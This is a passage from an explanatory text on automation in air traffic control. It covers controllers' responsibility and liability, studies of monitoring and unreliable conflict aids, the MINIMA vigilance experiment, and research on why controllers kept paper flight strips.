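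IFATCA also objects to a milder version, in which the machine handles routine events and the controller handles rare and complex ones. The Maastricht plan is close to this, but the objection is weaker there because complex flights turn up every day and controllers would keep practising on them. They would mainly lose practice in handling a full sector.

The federation also rejects scales of automation levels, such as one from SESAR whose top level has no human operator. IFATCA thinks such scales make removing the controller the goal of development. It would even replace the word "automation" with "technology", because it argues that a machine can work automatically only if somebody fully controls its inputs, which nobody can do in aviation. But an autopilot is automatic even though it flies through turbulence that nobody controls. Tests are needed to find out whether a machine copes with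 surprises better or worse than a person, because a definition can't settle that.

The guide's nine design principles are more practical. Six apply to any technology and three only to AI. Developers should try a tool with controllers of different ages and backgrounds, measure several things, test the tool alone and then with the systems around it, and keep checking it after it enters service. They should be careful about how many options it offers, since a list can overload a busy controller. An AI tool should be interpretable from the start, and developers should tell controllers what its training data did not cover.

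Before introducing a tool, the provider should also write down what problem it solves and how controllers will cope when it behaves unexpectedly. A team then rates the tool's effect on each skill that a controller needs, from −2 (strongly negative) to +2 (strongly positive). In a hypothetical example, a separation tool like the one at Brest might score +2 for maintaining separation and −1 for anticipating traffic. Specialists in human factors then study how controllers do the work, using observation, simulation and interviews. They need several methods because, according to IFATCA, users do not always give a full account and controllers who dislike a project may mark it down.

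Controllers often join a project too late to help decide what a tool is for or whether anyone needs it. IFATCA complains in *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025) that controllers first see many tools in the simulator, after others have made those decisions.

In its 2026 report, the federation sees promise for AI in forecasting weather and traffic flows and in processing speech and images. But it suspects that researchers expect too much of AI in the controller's core work of keeping aircraft separated. It also accepts that a new tool may add to the workload, provided that safety improves.

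### Who answers for a collision

The argument from responsibility starts from the premise that only people can answer for an accident. Blaming someone who could not have prevented the accident is unfair and does nothing for safety. A controller who remains responsible for separation therefore needs to know about a conflict and have the authority and time to prevent a collision.

A veto gives controllers the final say only if they have time to assess the proposed action. The controllers who advised on CODA thought five seconds was too short even for routine tasks. Deciding whether to veto a turn for aircraft B would take longer, because the controller would first have to examine the surrounding traffic.

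This argument applies only if controllers stay responsible, though, and a state could instead move responsibility to the provider or the manufacturer. IFATCA accepts this. Its policy is that controllers' responsibility should fall proportionately as automation increases and they become less able to intervene. That is hard to reconcile with its advice to stop using levels of automation, because a court applying the policy would need some such scale.

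The federation would divide responsibility among designers, managers, regulators and politicians as well as controllers. That reflects how accidents happen, but it leaves open how much each should bear. No one had settled this for AERA 3 either.

The 2025 paper describes a dilemma that arises even if the machine only gives advice. If a controller rejects advice that seems wrong and an aircraft then loses separation, IFATCA expects that the controller will in practice be blamed for ignoring the machine. Under the federation's policy, however, a controller who follows an automated resolution into a loss of separation is not responsible. Controllers who want to stay out of trouble therefore have a reason to accept doubtful advice, and an optional tool becomes compulsory without anyone having decided that it should. IFATCA says controllers should be free not to use an AI tool until the question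 of liability is settled.

The federation's policies do not bind any court, and the paper acknowledges that each state's legal system decides who is responsible. In the United States, the FAA's manual makes ensuring separation the first duty of both members of a sector team. But under the Federal Tort Claims Act, victims of a federal controller's negligence sue the government, and the law generally protects the controller from a personal claim for damages. If a machine took over separation, the government could still pay damages, but the FAA would have to revise its manual to specify whose duty separation was.

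The European Union has concentrated on the conditions for approving a system. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, calls its approach to AI human-centred and lists human oversight, transparency and monitoring in service among the things authorities should consider. According to the 2025 paper, EASA asks in its guidance for systems that let the user reject their suggestions, but that also detect a poor decision by the user when time is short, raise an alert and help. The controller stays in command, while the system monitors the controller's decisions.

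The European and international pilots' associations, ECA and IFALPA, make much the same case about the cockpit. They hold that AI must support pilots and not replace them, and that people must keep full control and accountability. All these bodies represent people whose jobs are at stake, which is a reason to check their factual claims against evidence from elsewhere. IFATCA itself lists controllers' legitimate fear for their jobs among the obstacles to AI.

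### Where others would let the machine do more

The National Research Council panel also wanted controllers to keep authority over separation, but its 1998 recommendations allow more automation than IFATCA's policy does because they vary by task.

| | National Research Council panel | IFATCA |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions with little uncertainty and risk | High levels of automation recommended | AI may support the controller's decision but not replace it |
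| Decisions with more uncertainty or risk | The machine may suggest one preferred option | The same rule applies |
| Going further | Possible if designers can protect awareness, skill and teamwork, and ensure recovery from failure | Ruled out for AI |
| Scales of automation | Separate scales for information, decisions and actions | Advises against all of them |

The panel did not say how much risk counts as little. Two aircraft cruising towards the same point on a calm night are easy to predict, but a mistake would be as serious as ever. A cautious reader would therefore put all separation in the second row. Someone who defines risk as probability times harm might put separation on quiet nights in the first row, as EUROCONTROL does with its plan for automatic control of night traffic at Maastricht.

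For riskier decisions, the panel wanted the controller to carry out the software's suggestion by hand or by voice. If the software proposes a turn, the controller has to say the heading aloud to the pilot, which makes them more likely to think about it. A single key that accepts the proposal and sends it by data link would save a few seconds but remove that check.

The panel also recommended that everyone involved always be able to see whether the controller, the pilot or the machine has authority. ERASMUS would have had difficulty meeting this requirement because its speed changes were hidden.

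EUROCONTROL made a broader promise. In the mid-1990s, the journalist Learmount quoted its head of human resources, Chris Clark, in Flight International as saying that controllers would play an "executive - not just a monitoring - role" for the foreseeable future. Clark's colleague Manfred Barbarino made the left-over argument from the employer's side. He wanted to work out which tasks suited people and which suited machines, instead of automating as much as possible and leaving controllers with the rest.

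The promise put few limits on technology. Clark's team expected data link to replace most speech and many aircraft to fly direct routes instead of airways. Clark also said there was almost no contact with the companies that made the workstations, and expected to have more influence on how controllers used the equipment than on what it could do. About thirty years later, EUROCONTROL's centre was developing ARGOS, and the controllers' role that Clark had described for the foreseeable future had become one of several options.

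### How long a takeover takes

The panel described the concern about monitoring in terms that engineers can use. Safety after a machine fails depends on the margin between the time available before aircraft get too close and the time controllers need to recover. Automation can reduce this margin by letting more aircraft into the same airspace, which leaves less time, and by leaving controllers out of practice, so that they need longer to recover.

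Suppose a machine responsible for aircraft A and B fails three minutes before their closest approach. They will come within 5 miles of each other about 22 seconds before that point. If the instruction, the pilot's reply and a climb of 1,000 feet together take a minute, the controller has to start speaking at least 82 seconds before the closest approach. That leaves 98 seconds to notice the failure, find the pair and choose the climb.

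Suppose half of all controllers can do this within 60 seconds, but one in twenty needs two minutes (both times are invented). A safety study that used the median would find 38 seconds to spare, even though one controller in twenty would be 22 seconds too late. The panel warned policy makers about this choice between typical and worst-case times.

It also described how a useful planning tool could make recovery harder. If the planning controller uses the tool to give aircraft the direct routes they ask for, the traffic becomes more complex. After a sudden failure, the executive controller would have to separate aircraft on routes that the planning controller chose for reasons the executive may not know.

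The panel proposed regular training and, where possible, recovery procedures that do not rely on skills likely to fade. AERA's stored backup clearances were an early attempt at such a procedure.

Even without automation, controllers lose skills they rarely use. On 10 June 1990 a windscreen panel blew out of a British Airways One-Eleven at 17,000 feet, and a steward held on to the captain, who was partly outside the aircraft, until it had landed. The London controller was not used to emergencies and offered the co-pilot choices when he needed a heading to the nearest suitable runway. Learmount reports that this wasted several minutes. Sue Baker, a psychologist at the British aviation authority, recommended regular emergency training, and controllers began receiving it immediately. Similar training could presumably maintain some of the skills that automation takes over, but it would cost more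 because controllers would have many more skills to practise.

### What happens when the aid is wrong

The best-known experiments on unreliable aids used experienced, fully qualified controllers. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave them a conflict-detection aid in a simulation of free flight, a concept in which pilots have more freedom to choose their own routes. In the first experiment, the aid was reliable, and controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload with it. The aid in the second experiment was inaccurate, and controllers were better at detecting a particular conflict without it.

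An earlier free-flight simulation with 18 controllers tested monitoring more directly. The controllers were worse at detecting conflicts when they passively monitored traffic than when they actively controlled it. Heavy traffic also made detection worse, which complicates the argument for both sides, since relieving controllers in heavy traffic is the main reason for giving work to a machine.

In an experiment reported by General Aviation News (2009), Arathi Sethumadhavan trained 72 people to use a simple simulator with four levels of automation. When the system failed, those who had worked with more automation were less able to detect collisions. She concluded that designers should look for the right level and type of automation, which is a weaker claim than saying a person must make every decision. The participants had only just learned the simulator, so the effect could be smaller for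 working controllers, who have years of experience to draw on. It could be larger if those controllers had used the automation for years.

The experiments agree that a failing aid can leave people worse off than no aid. They do not show that controllers should do without one. Suppose controllers detect a share *m* of conflicts without the aid, a larger share *a* when it works, and a smaller share *f* when it misses the conflict. They do better overall with the aid as long as the proportion *p* of conflicts that it misses satisfies

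$$p<\frac{a-m}{a-f}$$

An aid can make controllers less vigilant and still help them find more conflicts overall. In a hypothetical case, controllers find 95 per cent of conflicts unaided, 99 per cent when the aid works and only 60 per cent of the conflicts it misses. They would then find more conflicts with the aid than without it, as long as it missed fewer than about one in ten.

The formula treats failures as isolated, but a power cut can remove the aid for every pair of aircraft at once, in a sector that is busier than it would have been without the aid. The panel was concerned about this kind of failure, and we can learn little about it from a single missed conflict.

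### MINIMA and the watchful controller

A European project called MINIMA tried to solve the monitoring problem by returning work from the machine to controllers. DLR led the project, with partners that included the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and the University of Bologna. *Evaluation Results* (Berberian, Kraemer and colleagues, 2018) describes the test, which involved 15 Italian controllers and produced usable data from 13.

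Each controller supervised two 45-minute runs of busy traffic around an airport, in random order. Software sequenced the arrivals and sent them instructions, and the controller had to step in only if a conflict or emergency arose. In one run, the automation stayed at a high level throughout. In the other, a program monitored the controller's brain activity through electrodes on the scalp and checked every five minutes whether vigilance had dropped. If so, the system returned some traffic to manual control or drew attention to aircraft the controller had not looked at.

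The adaptive system raised controllers' average vigilance score (p = 0.042) and reduced the time they spent in a state of low vigilance (p = 0.0027). With 13 people, these p-values correspond to differences of roughly 0.6 and 1.0 standard deviations, which are medium and large effects. The controllers also looked at new aircraft sooner, and that difference was large but only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

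| Average result | Constant high automation | Adaptive automation |
|---|---|---|
| Time until first look at a new aircraft, low vigilance | 390 seconds | 378 seconds |
| Time until first look at a new aircraft, high vigilance | 354 seconds | 249 seconds |
| Time without a loss of separation, low vigilance | 89 per cent | 91 per cent |
| Time without a loss of separation, high vigilance | 97 per cent | 82 per cent |
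| Overall workload score out of 100 | 38 | 43 |

The brain measure should be interpreted with care, because the program learned what high and low vigilance looked like from a dull 15-minute session in which each controller answered two questions near the beginning and none after that. A high score therefore means that the brain activity resembled the start of such a session. In a preliminary test with five controllers, the program distinguished the beginning of a run from the end with 82 per cent accuracy on average. That is good enough for research, but it would mean frequent mistakes in a control room.

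Controllers were most alert with the adaptive system running, but losses of separation then added up to 18 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent under constant automation. The overall difference between the two runs was of borderline significance (p = 0.050). Perhaps the adaptive system kept controllers alert by giving them a larger area and more aircraft to handle themselves, and they did this less well than the software. Berberian and colleagues suggested disregarding the performance results altogether, because some controllers believed that the simulator was ignoring their instructions and may have stopped giving them.

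The SESAR Joint Undertaking's project summary, *MItigating Negative Impacts of Monitoring high levels of Automation*, still lists "improved safety and performance" among the benefits. The experiment supports the claim about vigilance but not the one about safety. Like the eye-movement study in ERASMUS, it measured attention, which is useful only if it leads to better control.

MINIMA also had no run in which controllers did the whole job manually, so it cannot show that monitoring is worse than controlling. The researchers concluded that vigilance fell steadily under constant automation, but they had too few participants to test the trend over time. A paired comparison of 13 people has at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about 0.85 standard deviations or larger, so the lack of significant differences in workload and mind-wandering is only weak evidence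 that there were none.

Rare failures are even harder to study. If controllers failed to recover from one breakdown in a hundred, and each of the 13 faced one breakdown, the study would have an 88 per cent chance of seeing no failed recovery. People in a simulator also expect something to go wrong, because they know that researchers have invited them for a reason. The panel pointed out that reaction times from a simulator would need adjusting before anyone applied them to a control room, and recommended research on how to do it. A 45-minute run is even less useful for studying how skills fade over years.

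### If people monitor badly, why have a monitor?

Supporters of more automation can accept all these findings and draw the opposite conclusion. They can argue that if people are poor at watching a machine, designers should stop asking them to do it. Computers already pass flight-plan data from sector to sector without a controller checking each message, and this doesn't reduce anyone's awareness. The danger arises when the machine does the work but a person has to be ready to take over if it fails. Either returning to manual control or automating fully would avoid that arrangement.

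The panel's example of the arrangement in between came from some airports with closely spaced parallel runways, where a controller watches the final approaches on a special radar display and steps in if an aircraft strays. Some highly experienced controllers disliked this passive role, and the panel thought controllers in it might speak to pilots too rarely to stay alert. It suggested combining the position with ordinary approach control, so that the controller would also have active work. A supporter of full automation would ask why the display could not warn the pilots directly.

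Unaided controllers make mistakes too. FAA researchers re-created incidents in which controller error had led to a loss of separation, and stopped each re-creation at the time of the error and at one other point. Workload was higher at the time of the error, and under high workload controllers seemed to pay less attention to some aircraft to keep track of what mattered more. So active control does not guarantee awareness of the whole sector, and a tool that tracks the neglected aircraft could prevent some of these errors. The researchers also warned that passive monitoring might reduce controllers' awareness.

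The reply works for any task the machine can finish without a person stepping in. By December 2026, nobody had shown that a machine could keep aircraft separated without that help, and even the improved version of Hawk, the British agent, had failed its exam on safety. In its first report, published by the National Academies in 1997, the panel found that controllers' skills were increasingly making up for old and unreliable equipment, and judged that some system failure was inevitable however good the engineering. Without a controller to compensate, the machine would have to handle its own failures as well as the traffic.

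Some of the evidence about poor monitoring comes from cockpits, and the same report cautioned that not all of it would apply to air traffic control. A pilot supervises one aircraft and can often feel what it is doing, while a controller supervises many and knows them only through a display and a radio. That could make it harder for a controller to take over from the automation. But a controller can stop more aircraft from entering the sector, an option that has no equivalent for a pilot.

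That option matters for the most demanding of IFATCA's policies, which requires that controllers always be able to manage their airspace safely if their tools fail. Applied strictly, the policy would cancel much of the gain from automation. Controllers at Brest, for example, might not be able to handle the higher traffic limits there if they suddenly lost their new tools. IFATCA's 2025 paper suggests cutting traffic after a failure to whatever level the controllers' remaining skills allow. The policy is workable if they can keep traffic safe while the sector empties.

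Controllers using older equipment have managed traffic through major failures. Learmount describes three complete mains failures at the London control centre within 15 years. The controllers had a few battery-powered displays and a clear idea of the traffic they had been handling. They stopped departures, kept new aircraft out, and handled the remaining aircraft until there were few enough to separate without radar. Power returned within an hour each time. Dublin's controllers did something similar after lightning knocked out nearly all their screens.

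## Why controllers kept paper strips

French controllers said they kept paper flight strips partly because the strips stay readable in a power cut. Over the years they had accepted better radar displays fairly easily, since nobody had proposed taking the radar away, but they resisted most attempts to replace paper strips with strips on a screen.

In the 1990s CENA, the research centre that developed ERATO, sponsored a study of how controllers actually used their paper strips, to learn how to help them move to "more modern" systems. Wendy Mackay's *Is Paper Safer?* reports the results, which made her doubt that the strips should be replaced at all.

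### Four months with one Paris team

Mackay followed team 9-West at the Athis-Mons centre, near Orly airport, for four months, including nights and weekends. The centre handled some of the most complex traffic in Europe, over about a fifth of France. The team had four senior controllers, six other qualified controllers and five students. For six weeks Mackay and her colleagues only watched and asked questions. Then they began filming sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, in sunshine and storms, with and without strikes. They took detailed notes on more than 100 hours of work, including almost 50 hours of video, and analysed ten sessions closely. They also checked their interpretations by showing the controllers edited clips.

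A printer produces each strip a few minutes before the aircraft arrives, and the controller then adds to it by hand. One strip in the study was for Air France flight 540, a Boeing 737 flying from Bordeaux to Orly at flight level 310.

| Printed on the strip | Added by the controller | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The code for Orly | A circle | The flight will go to Orly's approach controllers to land |
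| The requested level, 310 | A slash | The controller has authorised the level and the pilot has agreed |
| The level in this sector, 310 | "250", underlined, with a downward arrow | They have agreed on a new level and the aircraft is descending |
| Four beacons, with the expected time at each | A "V" over the last one | The pilot may fly straight there and skip the two in between |

On a paper strip, an underlined level is the legal record of what the controller and pilot agreed. A circle lets the controller glance down a column of strips and pick out the aircraft that are about to descend.

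Controllers also use the position of a strip to remind themselves what they intend to do. They put the strips of two conflicting aircraft side by side, slide a strip partly out of line, or hold the strip they will deal with next. For aircraft A and B, the crossing pair from the first section, a controller might put the two strips together and leave B's sticking out until B has turned.

Controllers also use the strips to establish who is responsible for each aircraft. When traffic builds up and the team splits a group of sectors between two positions, controllers carry the strips across the room. Everyone understands that whoever picks up a strip takes over that aircraft.

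The two controllers on a sector team coordinate much of their work without talking. The planning controller overhears the executive on the radio and can see which strips the executive is working on. If a new flight does not matter yet, the planner keeps its strip out of the executive's sight. If it will matter soon, the planner moves the strip to the edge of the executive's view, and if it is urgent, puts it on top of the board. The executive can deal with the flight at once or finish something else first. The two can also write on different strips at the same time and check each other's notes later.

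Mackay thought handling the strips mattered as much as writing on them. Putting a new strip in its holder makes the controller register the flight. Most controllers who take over a position touch every strip and move some of them, and they rarely take more than a minute to start directing traffic. All controllers check the aircraft one by one, looking at the radar and then at the strip, whether they have one flight or two dozen. Several distrusted tools that would spare them this routine when they were busy, because they feared the tools would make quiet periods duller and inattention easier.

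Paper strips also helped controllers handle the unexpected. Pilots carrying parachutists do not file regular flight plans and can stay up for hours, so controllers wrote the details of these flights on the back of an ordinary strip. When the strip printers broke down, which happened fairly often, controllers wrote out the strips by hand. Power failures were more frequent than usual during the study because builders were working in the control room.

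These observations show what controllers used strips for, but not that controllers would have been less safe without them. Mackay had no comparable Paris team working on screens, and she acknowledged that the benefits were hard to measure. Paper strips can also be misplaced. One student put a strip in his pocket when he was too busy to deal with it, and then could not remember where it was. Controllers wrote on the strips most in medium traffic and as little as possible when traffic became complex, though they kept touching the strips throughout.

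Some of the silent cooperation can survive on a screen. The controllers who tested AMANDA's shared electronic workspace hardly spoke to each other either.

### The electronic strips nobody looked at

Mackay compared eight control rooms in France and the Netherlands to find out how much of this was specific to Athis-Mons. They included the en-route centres at Paris, Bordeaux, Amsterdam and Maastricht, and towers and approach rooms. The visits outside Athis-Mons lasted only a few hours to two days each, with an hour or two of filming.

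Mackay visited Maastricht because people said it had got rid of paper, but she found that it had done so only in its simplest sectors. Controllers there had an improved radar display and a second screen with electronic strips. Her host, who was not a controller, told her that they had switched from paper to electronic strips. In two days, the only person she saw use the electronic strips was a student taking a qualification test. The others ignored them and said they were useless because they arranged themselves automatically.

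Every controller at Maastricht still kept a paper pad, made from the backs of old flight strips, for writing notes. One said she did not always reread her notes, but that writing a decision down helped her remember it.

The traffic was very different from that in Paris:

| | Maastricht | Paris (west) |
|---|---|---|
| Sectors at one position | At most 3 | Up to 11 |
| Direction of traffic | One way | Both ways |
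| Crossing points in a sector | 1 | Up to 12 |
| Time an aircraft stays | 2 to 5 minutes | 25 minutes or more on average |

Aircraft passed through Maastricht's airspace so quickly that controllers could mostly react to what they saw on the radar. About 80 per cent of their conversations were to greet an aircraft or hand it on. Controllers in Paris had to remember what they had planned for a flight twenty minutes earlier. The comparison suggests that simple sectors need strips less, but it cannot show how Paris would have managed without them, because Maastricht, which had no strips, also had easy traffic.

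At the Amsterdam approach centre, another host assured Mackay that controllers never wrote on strips any more. He let her take about 50 used strips, and 80 per cent had writing on them. The centre was trying to reduce its use of paper, and controllers had responded by leaving notes on the desk and sticking others to the radar screen. Mackay asked whether standard marks on a strip were safer than improvised notes that nobody else might understand.

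Each control room arranged its strips differently. Paris controllers grouped them by destination or by possible conflict. Bordeaux controllers laid them on a stepped table in roughly the geographical positions of the aircraft, and the planner slid each strip towards the executive as the flight crossed the airspace. They said the table was "getting yellow" when it was filling up with yellow strips. *Public Artefact*, a summary of British fieldwork, describes strips in order of altitude, with flights about to enter the airspace on the left. In each room, a colleague who knew the local system could read the traffic from the board. Software may sort the strips into a neater list, but the order then no longer records the controller's decisions.

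Sociologists working alongside computer scientists did the British fieldwork. In *From ethnographic record to system design*, Hughes, Randall and Shapiro (1992) tried to turn observations of controllers into advice for software engineers, and warned that engineers could easily overlook the cooperative side of the work. With their colleague Richard Harper, they also argued that strips were a means of communication. A second summary of their study, *Artifact as an Audit Trail*, describes teams of two controllers, two assistants and a chief, who sat close enough to watch and overhear one another. Because controllers noted each change on the strip, anyone in the team could see what had happened to a flight.

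### Turning paper into the interface

Mackay argued that the replacements failed because their designers had copied the information printed on the strip but left out what controllers did with it. Engineers worked from official rules and written procedures. They divided the job into separate tasks for separate people, which simplified the software but made it harder for controllers to cooperate. Some engineers saw no functional difference between writing on a strip and choosing a new value from a menu with a mouse.

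She proposed keeping the paper strips and having controllers use them to communicate with the computer. Controllers would go on writing on strips and moving them as before, and the system would detect the changes. *Reinventing the Familiar* (Mackay, Fayard and colleagues, 1998) describes a year in which controllers and researchers developed prototypes of these augmented strips. Mackay and her colleagues argued that augmented strips would be simpler to build than a replacement for paper. They would also let a centre add computer functions gradually, with controllers deciding how the interface developed.

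The idea is attractive because the computer would receive a new level without anyone typing it in. But if the system misread a handwritten 250 as 260, the controller and the conflict detection software would be working from different levels, and the strip would still look correct. The computer would therefore have to display what it had read, and the controller would have to check it. In 1996, Stéphane Chatty and Patrick Lecoanet, who also worked on French air traffic control, had designed a compromise in which controllers wrote their usual marks with an electronic pen.

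### American experiments without strips

In the United States, *Automation and Cognition in Air Traffic Control* (Vortac, Edwards and colleagues, 1994) reports an experiment on how controllers worked when their use of strips was restricted. The participants were 20 instructors, nearly all of those at the FAA's academy in Oklahoma City. Ten controlled simulated traffic with normal strips. The other ten had strips showing only 4 of the usual 31 items. They could not write on these strips, and the researchers had glued the holders together so that they could not move them either.

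The researchers expected the second group to forget more. V. David Hopkin, the British human factors consultant, had argued that controllers remember why they moved a strip because they moved it themselves. To test this kind of memory, the researchers had three pilots each make a request before their aircraft entered the sector. The instructor had to tell each pilot to stand by and recall the request when the aircraft arrived.

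The instructors with the glued strips remembered more of the requests and were better at predicting their own actions. When the researchers stopped the simulation and asked everyone to draw where certain aircraft would go in the next ten minutes, the drawings correctly showed whether the instructor would turn the aircraft in 29 of 36 cases with glued strips and 21 of 35 with normal ones. The two groups recalled aircraft positions about equally well, and an expert rated their work about the same.

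Vortac and colleagues suggested that the glued strips had freed the instructors from bookkeeping. Instructors with normal strips made an average of 127 marks in a half-hour run, or about one every 14 seconds, partly because American rules require a written record. Without that work, a controller might have more attention for what comes next.

The one sign of trouble came in another run, where the instructors with glued strips finished with about one more route change still to make than the others. The researchers advised taking this seriously. With only ten people in each group, the experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed smaller losses in performance.

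Two years later, the same group published a further study, *How Controllers Compensate for the Lack of Flight Progress Strips* (Albright, Truitt and colleagues, 1996), which tested 20 controllers at the Atlanta centre on a simulation of Pulaski, a busy high-altitude sector they knew. Each controller worked one 25-minute run with strips and one with only a notepad.

| Average per run | With strips | Without strips |
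|---|---|---|
| Time spent looking at the radar | 14.2 minutes | 19.0 minutes |
| Flight plans called up on the computer | 5.8 | 22.4 |
| Time to grant a pilot's request | 24 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Actions still to take at the end | 18.9 | 17.0 |

The first three differences were statistically significant. Controllers without strips had to look up a flight plan about every 67 seconds, yet they had more time for the radar. Several of them believed they had been able to watch it less. Neither the expert's ratings nor the controllers' estimates of their own workload differed significantly.

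Eleven controllers preferred the run with the notepad and nine preferred the run with the strips, but the group rated the strips as more useful. Four controllers wrote nothing on the notepad.

### Why the two kinds of study disagree

The American controllers worked alone, so the experiment can show whether one controller needs strips to separate aircraft, but little about what a team loses without them. Much of what Mackay and the British sociologists valued in strips involves a second person, such as the planner who moves a strip into the executive's view. Four of the Atlanta controllers remarked on the missing colleague. Coordination with other sectors, which is usually part of that colleague's job, was also rated lowest. Only 5 of the 20 controllers did it satisfactorily with strips, and 6 without.

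The Atlanta study was also too short to capture rare events. The 20 runs without strips totaled 8 hours and 20 minutes of traffic and included no shift change, power failure or slow night. The expert rated one controller in each condition unsatisfactory on separation, too few to show whether strips prevent losses of separation.

The field studies have the opposite weakness. They observed controllers using strips in many clever ways, but people use whatever is in front of them, so this does not prove that controllers need strips for any of those purposes. The experiments show how quickly people adapt. On their first run without strips, Atlanta's controllers found the information elsewhere and did their work about as well as with them.

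Local conditions also partly explain why some controllers kept paper strips. The FAA required controllers to mark their strips thoroughly, so removing the strips saved them a good deal of work. Paris controllers had less to gain from giving up the strips. They had to make some marks, but a few senior controllers wrote very little and often filled in the strips just before the next team arrived. Paris controllers also handled each aircraft for much longer than controllers in Maastricht's simple sectors, who managed with a radar screen and a notepad, much as controllers in Atlanta did.

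The Oklahoma group later studied how controllers used strips with real traffic. In *The Use of Flight Progress Strips While Working Live Traffic*, Durso, Batsakes and colleagues (2004) found that controllers used strips in much the same way in a variety of situations. But some uses depended on altitude, how many people were working the sector, and how they cooperated. That fits the idea that the two kinds of study had been describing different jobs.

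Funding does not explain the disagreement. The FAA was planning to replace its paper strips when it funded the American experiments, and one of its scientists took part in them. CENA also wanted to move controllers to computers, but it funded the best-known defence of paper.

### Why controllers objected

French engineers wanted controllers to enter into the computer every change they wrote by hand. When a controller clears Air France 540 to level 250 and notes it only on paper, the computer's conflict predictions are still based on level 310 and are therefore wrong. Controllers objected because they did not want to act as "input devices" for a system of unknown benefit while they had aircraft to separate. The objection surprised the engineers, who often mistook it for hostility to computers in general.

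Controllers who tested the new systems also said they were slower. A controller can find a paper strip with one hand, start writing on it with the other, then look up at the radar and reach for the telephone while finishing the note. A mouse occupies one hand and usually the eyes. Laboratory studies that Mackay cites found two-handed computer interfaces up to 40 per cent faster than one-handed ones, but designers of air traffic systems had mostly ignored them. In the Atlanta experiment, replies to pilots took 11 seconds longer without strips, which partly supports the complaint, though the delay probably came from looking up information rather than entering it.

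Controllers also had legal reasons for caution. As Mackay puts it, "Computers do not go to jail, controllers do." This helps explain why French controllers could refuse a system that office workers would have had to accept, because managers could hardly force equipment on people who would answer for an accident. Liability is less convincing as an argument for paper, since an electronic system can record each clearance with the exact time and might protect a careful controller better than a pencil mark. That protection depends on what the system keeps. The display the FAA was planning in 1994 would have kept only one previous value, whereas on paper the controller crosses out each old level and leaves the whole sequence visible.

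The French sociologist Sophie Poirot-Delpech, the historian of CAUTRA, argued that strips were part of a controller's identity. Controllers never see the aircraft they are responsible for, and the strip is a physical object that stands for each one. *Face à l'automate* (1994), a book by Gras, Moricot and colleagues that she co-edited, drew on several years of research among pilots, controllers and engineers and found that the three groups thought about danger differently. Engineers saw an accident as a small probability, remote in time, while controllers felt the risk at every moment of a shift. They were therefore likely to disagree about whether a new machine was safe enough.

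The management researcher Stuchlik (2000) similarly reported in *Les malentendus du contrôle aérien* that some French controllers felt they were symbolically carrying the aircraft, but did not feel that the rest of the organisation was carrying them. A crash could deeply affect them even if it happened in someone else's sector.

Identity may well explain the strength of feeling in France, but not the pattern elsewhere. Controllers seem to have defended the strip most where they had the most use for it. Those at Maastricht used their old strips as scrap paper, which suggests they were not attached to them as symbols. In Atlanta, a small majority preferred the run without strips.

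Bargaining also played a part. In 1965 the French authorities gave controllers a keyboard for entering changes to flight plans, and controllers demanded and got a bonus for using it. One of them later recalled that they would never have done it without "something interesting in exchange". The same equipment also put flight codes on the radar screen, which had previously shown only tiny identical blips, so it is unclear whether the controller meant the bonus or the better tool.

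French controllers did have bargaining power. One told Mackay that they could cut traffic by half just by following every rule. But controllers at Maastricht kept notes on scrap paper, and those in Amsterdam stuck notes to the radar, though nobody was paying them to. The unions did not reject electronic strips on principle, either. At a seminar in April 2000, Sophie Le Querler of the controllers' union SNCTA spoke of research to prepare for the end of handwritten notes. She was concerned about stress, which she thought controllers handle very differently when they build up their own notes with a pen than when a system does everything for them.

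The practical objections therefore explain the most. They explain why controllers readily accepted better radar, which helped them without requiring anything in return, but neglected automatically sorted strips. Legal responsibility and the threat of a strike gave controllers the power to act on those objections and, in 1965, the right to be paid for dropping them.

### A computer crash at Athis-Mons

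In March 2000 a new computer system crashed at one working position in the centre where Mackay had done her fieldwork. The controller did not notice for four minutes, during which the aircraft flew at least 40 kilometres. There was no audible alarm, only a red signal on another screen, which nobody saw. Stuchlik described the incident at a seminar a month later.

When he realised what had happened, the controller grabbed his handwritten notes and rushed to another position, but he had forgotten to unplug his headset. The cord pulled him back, he fell, and his notes scattered over the floor. He also knocked down part of the board used to track the situation, which disrupted the rest of the team. Stuchlik mentions no loss of separation, but his account is second-hand, so some details may be inaccurate.

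The incident supports the main practical argument for paper. When the computer crashed, the controller first reached for his notes, which still recorded his decisions. If the same computer had stored them, he would have lost both the traffic picture and his plan for it.

It also shows the limits of paper. In principle, a controller who keeps comparing the radar with the strips should soon notice that something is wrong, but here it took four minutes. There was also only one copy of the notes. If a second, independent computer had held them, the controller could have walked to the next position and read them on the screen. He needed an audible alarm and a record that did not depend on the main system. Paper is a cheap way to provide such a record, but not the only one.

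Stuchlik partly blamed the way such systems were designed. Controllers had begun to take part in the design, which he considered progress, but they were not necessarily the best controllers. He compared this with an Airbus project to which most airlines had sent their weaker pilots while keeping the good ones flying.

### The move to electronic strips

In the late 2000s, Maastricht was still the only centre controlling the upper airspace over Germany that did not rely on paper strips, according to Potthast's *Ethnography of a Paper Strip*. A Business Week cover story had recently used the strips to illustrate how outdated air traffic control was.

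*From Paper Flight Strips to Digital Strip Systems* (Huber, Gramlich and Grundgeiger, 2020) reports that by 2020 digital strips had replaced paper in Europe's lower-airspace centres, where providers hoped to increase capacity and safety. The French centre at Brest had made the change with ERATO a few years earlier.

Controllers at Brest also got more in return for entering data than Mackay's controllers would have. When they enter a clearance, the software can warn them if the aircraft deviates from it. Controllers got a similar return in 1965, when the keyboard came with flight codes on the radar.

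Mackay predicted that radical changes to established working methods would probably lead to dangerous and perhaps fatal situations. Losses of separation at Brest fell after the switch, which does not support her prediction, though the new safety tools there may have masked some harm. Her warning about reliability was more accurate, given the technical failures that followed the switch.

The earlier ethnographies had also led people to expect a radical change in how controllers worked. Huber and colleagues examined that expectation and described both changes and similarities with the paper system. Some of the old methods evidently survived the loss of paper, perhaps because designers had learned from the earlier failures. In *Designing Electronic Flight Strips for Air Traffic Control*, Holen set out to design a new system at a Norwegian university. He began with the research on paper strips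 and the lessons of previous replacements, and he also considered whether controllers could do without strips altogether.

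## Systems and methods brought from other countries

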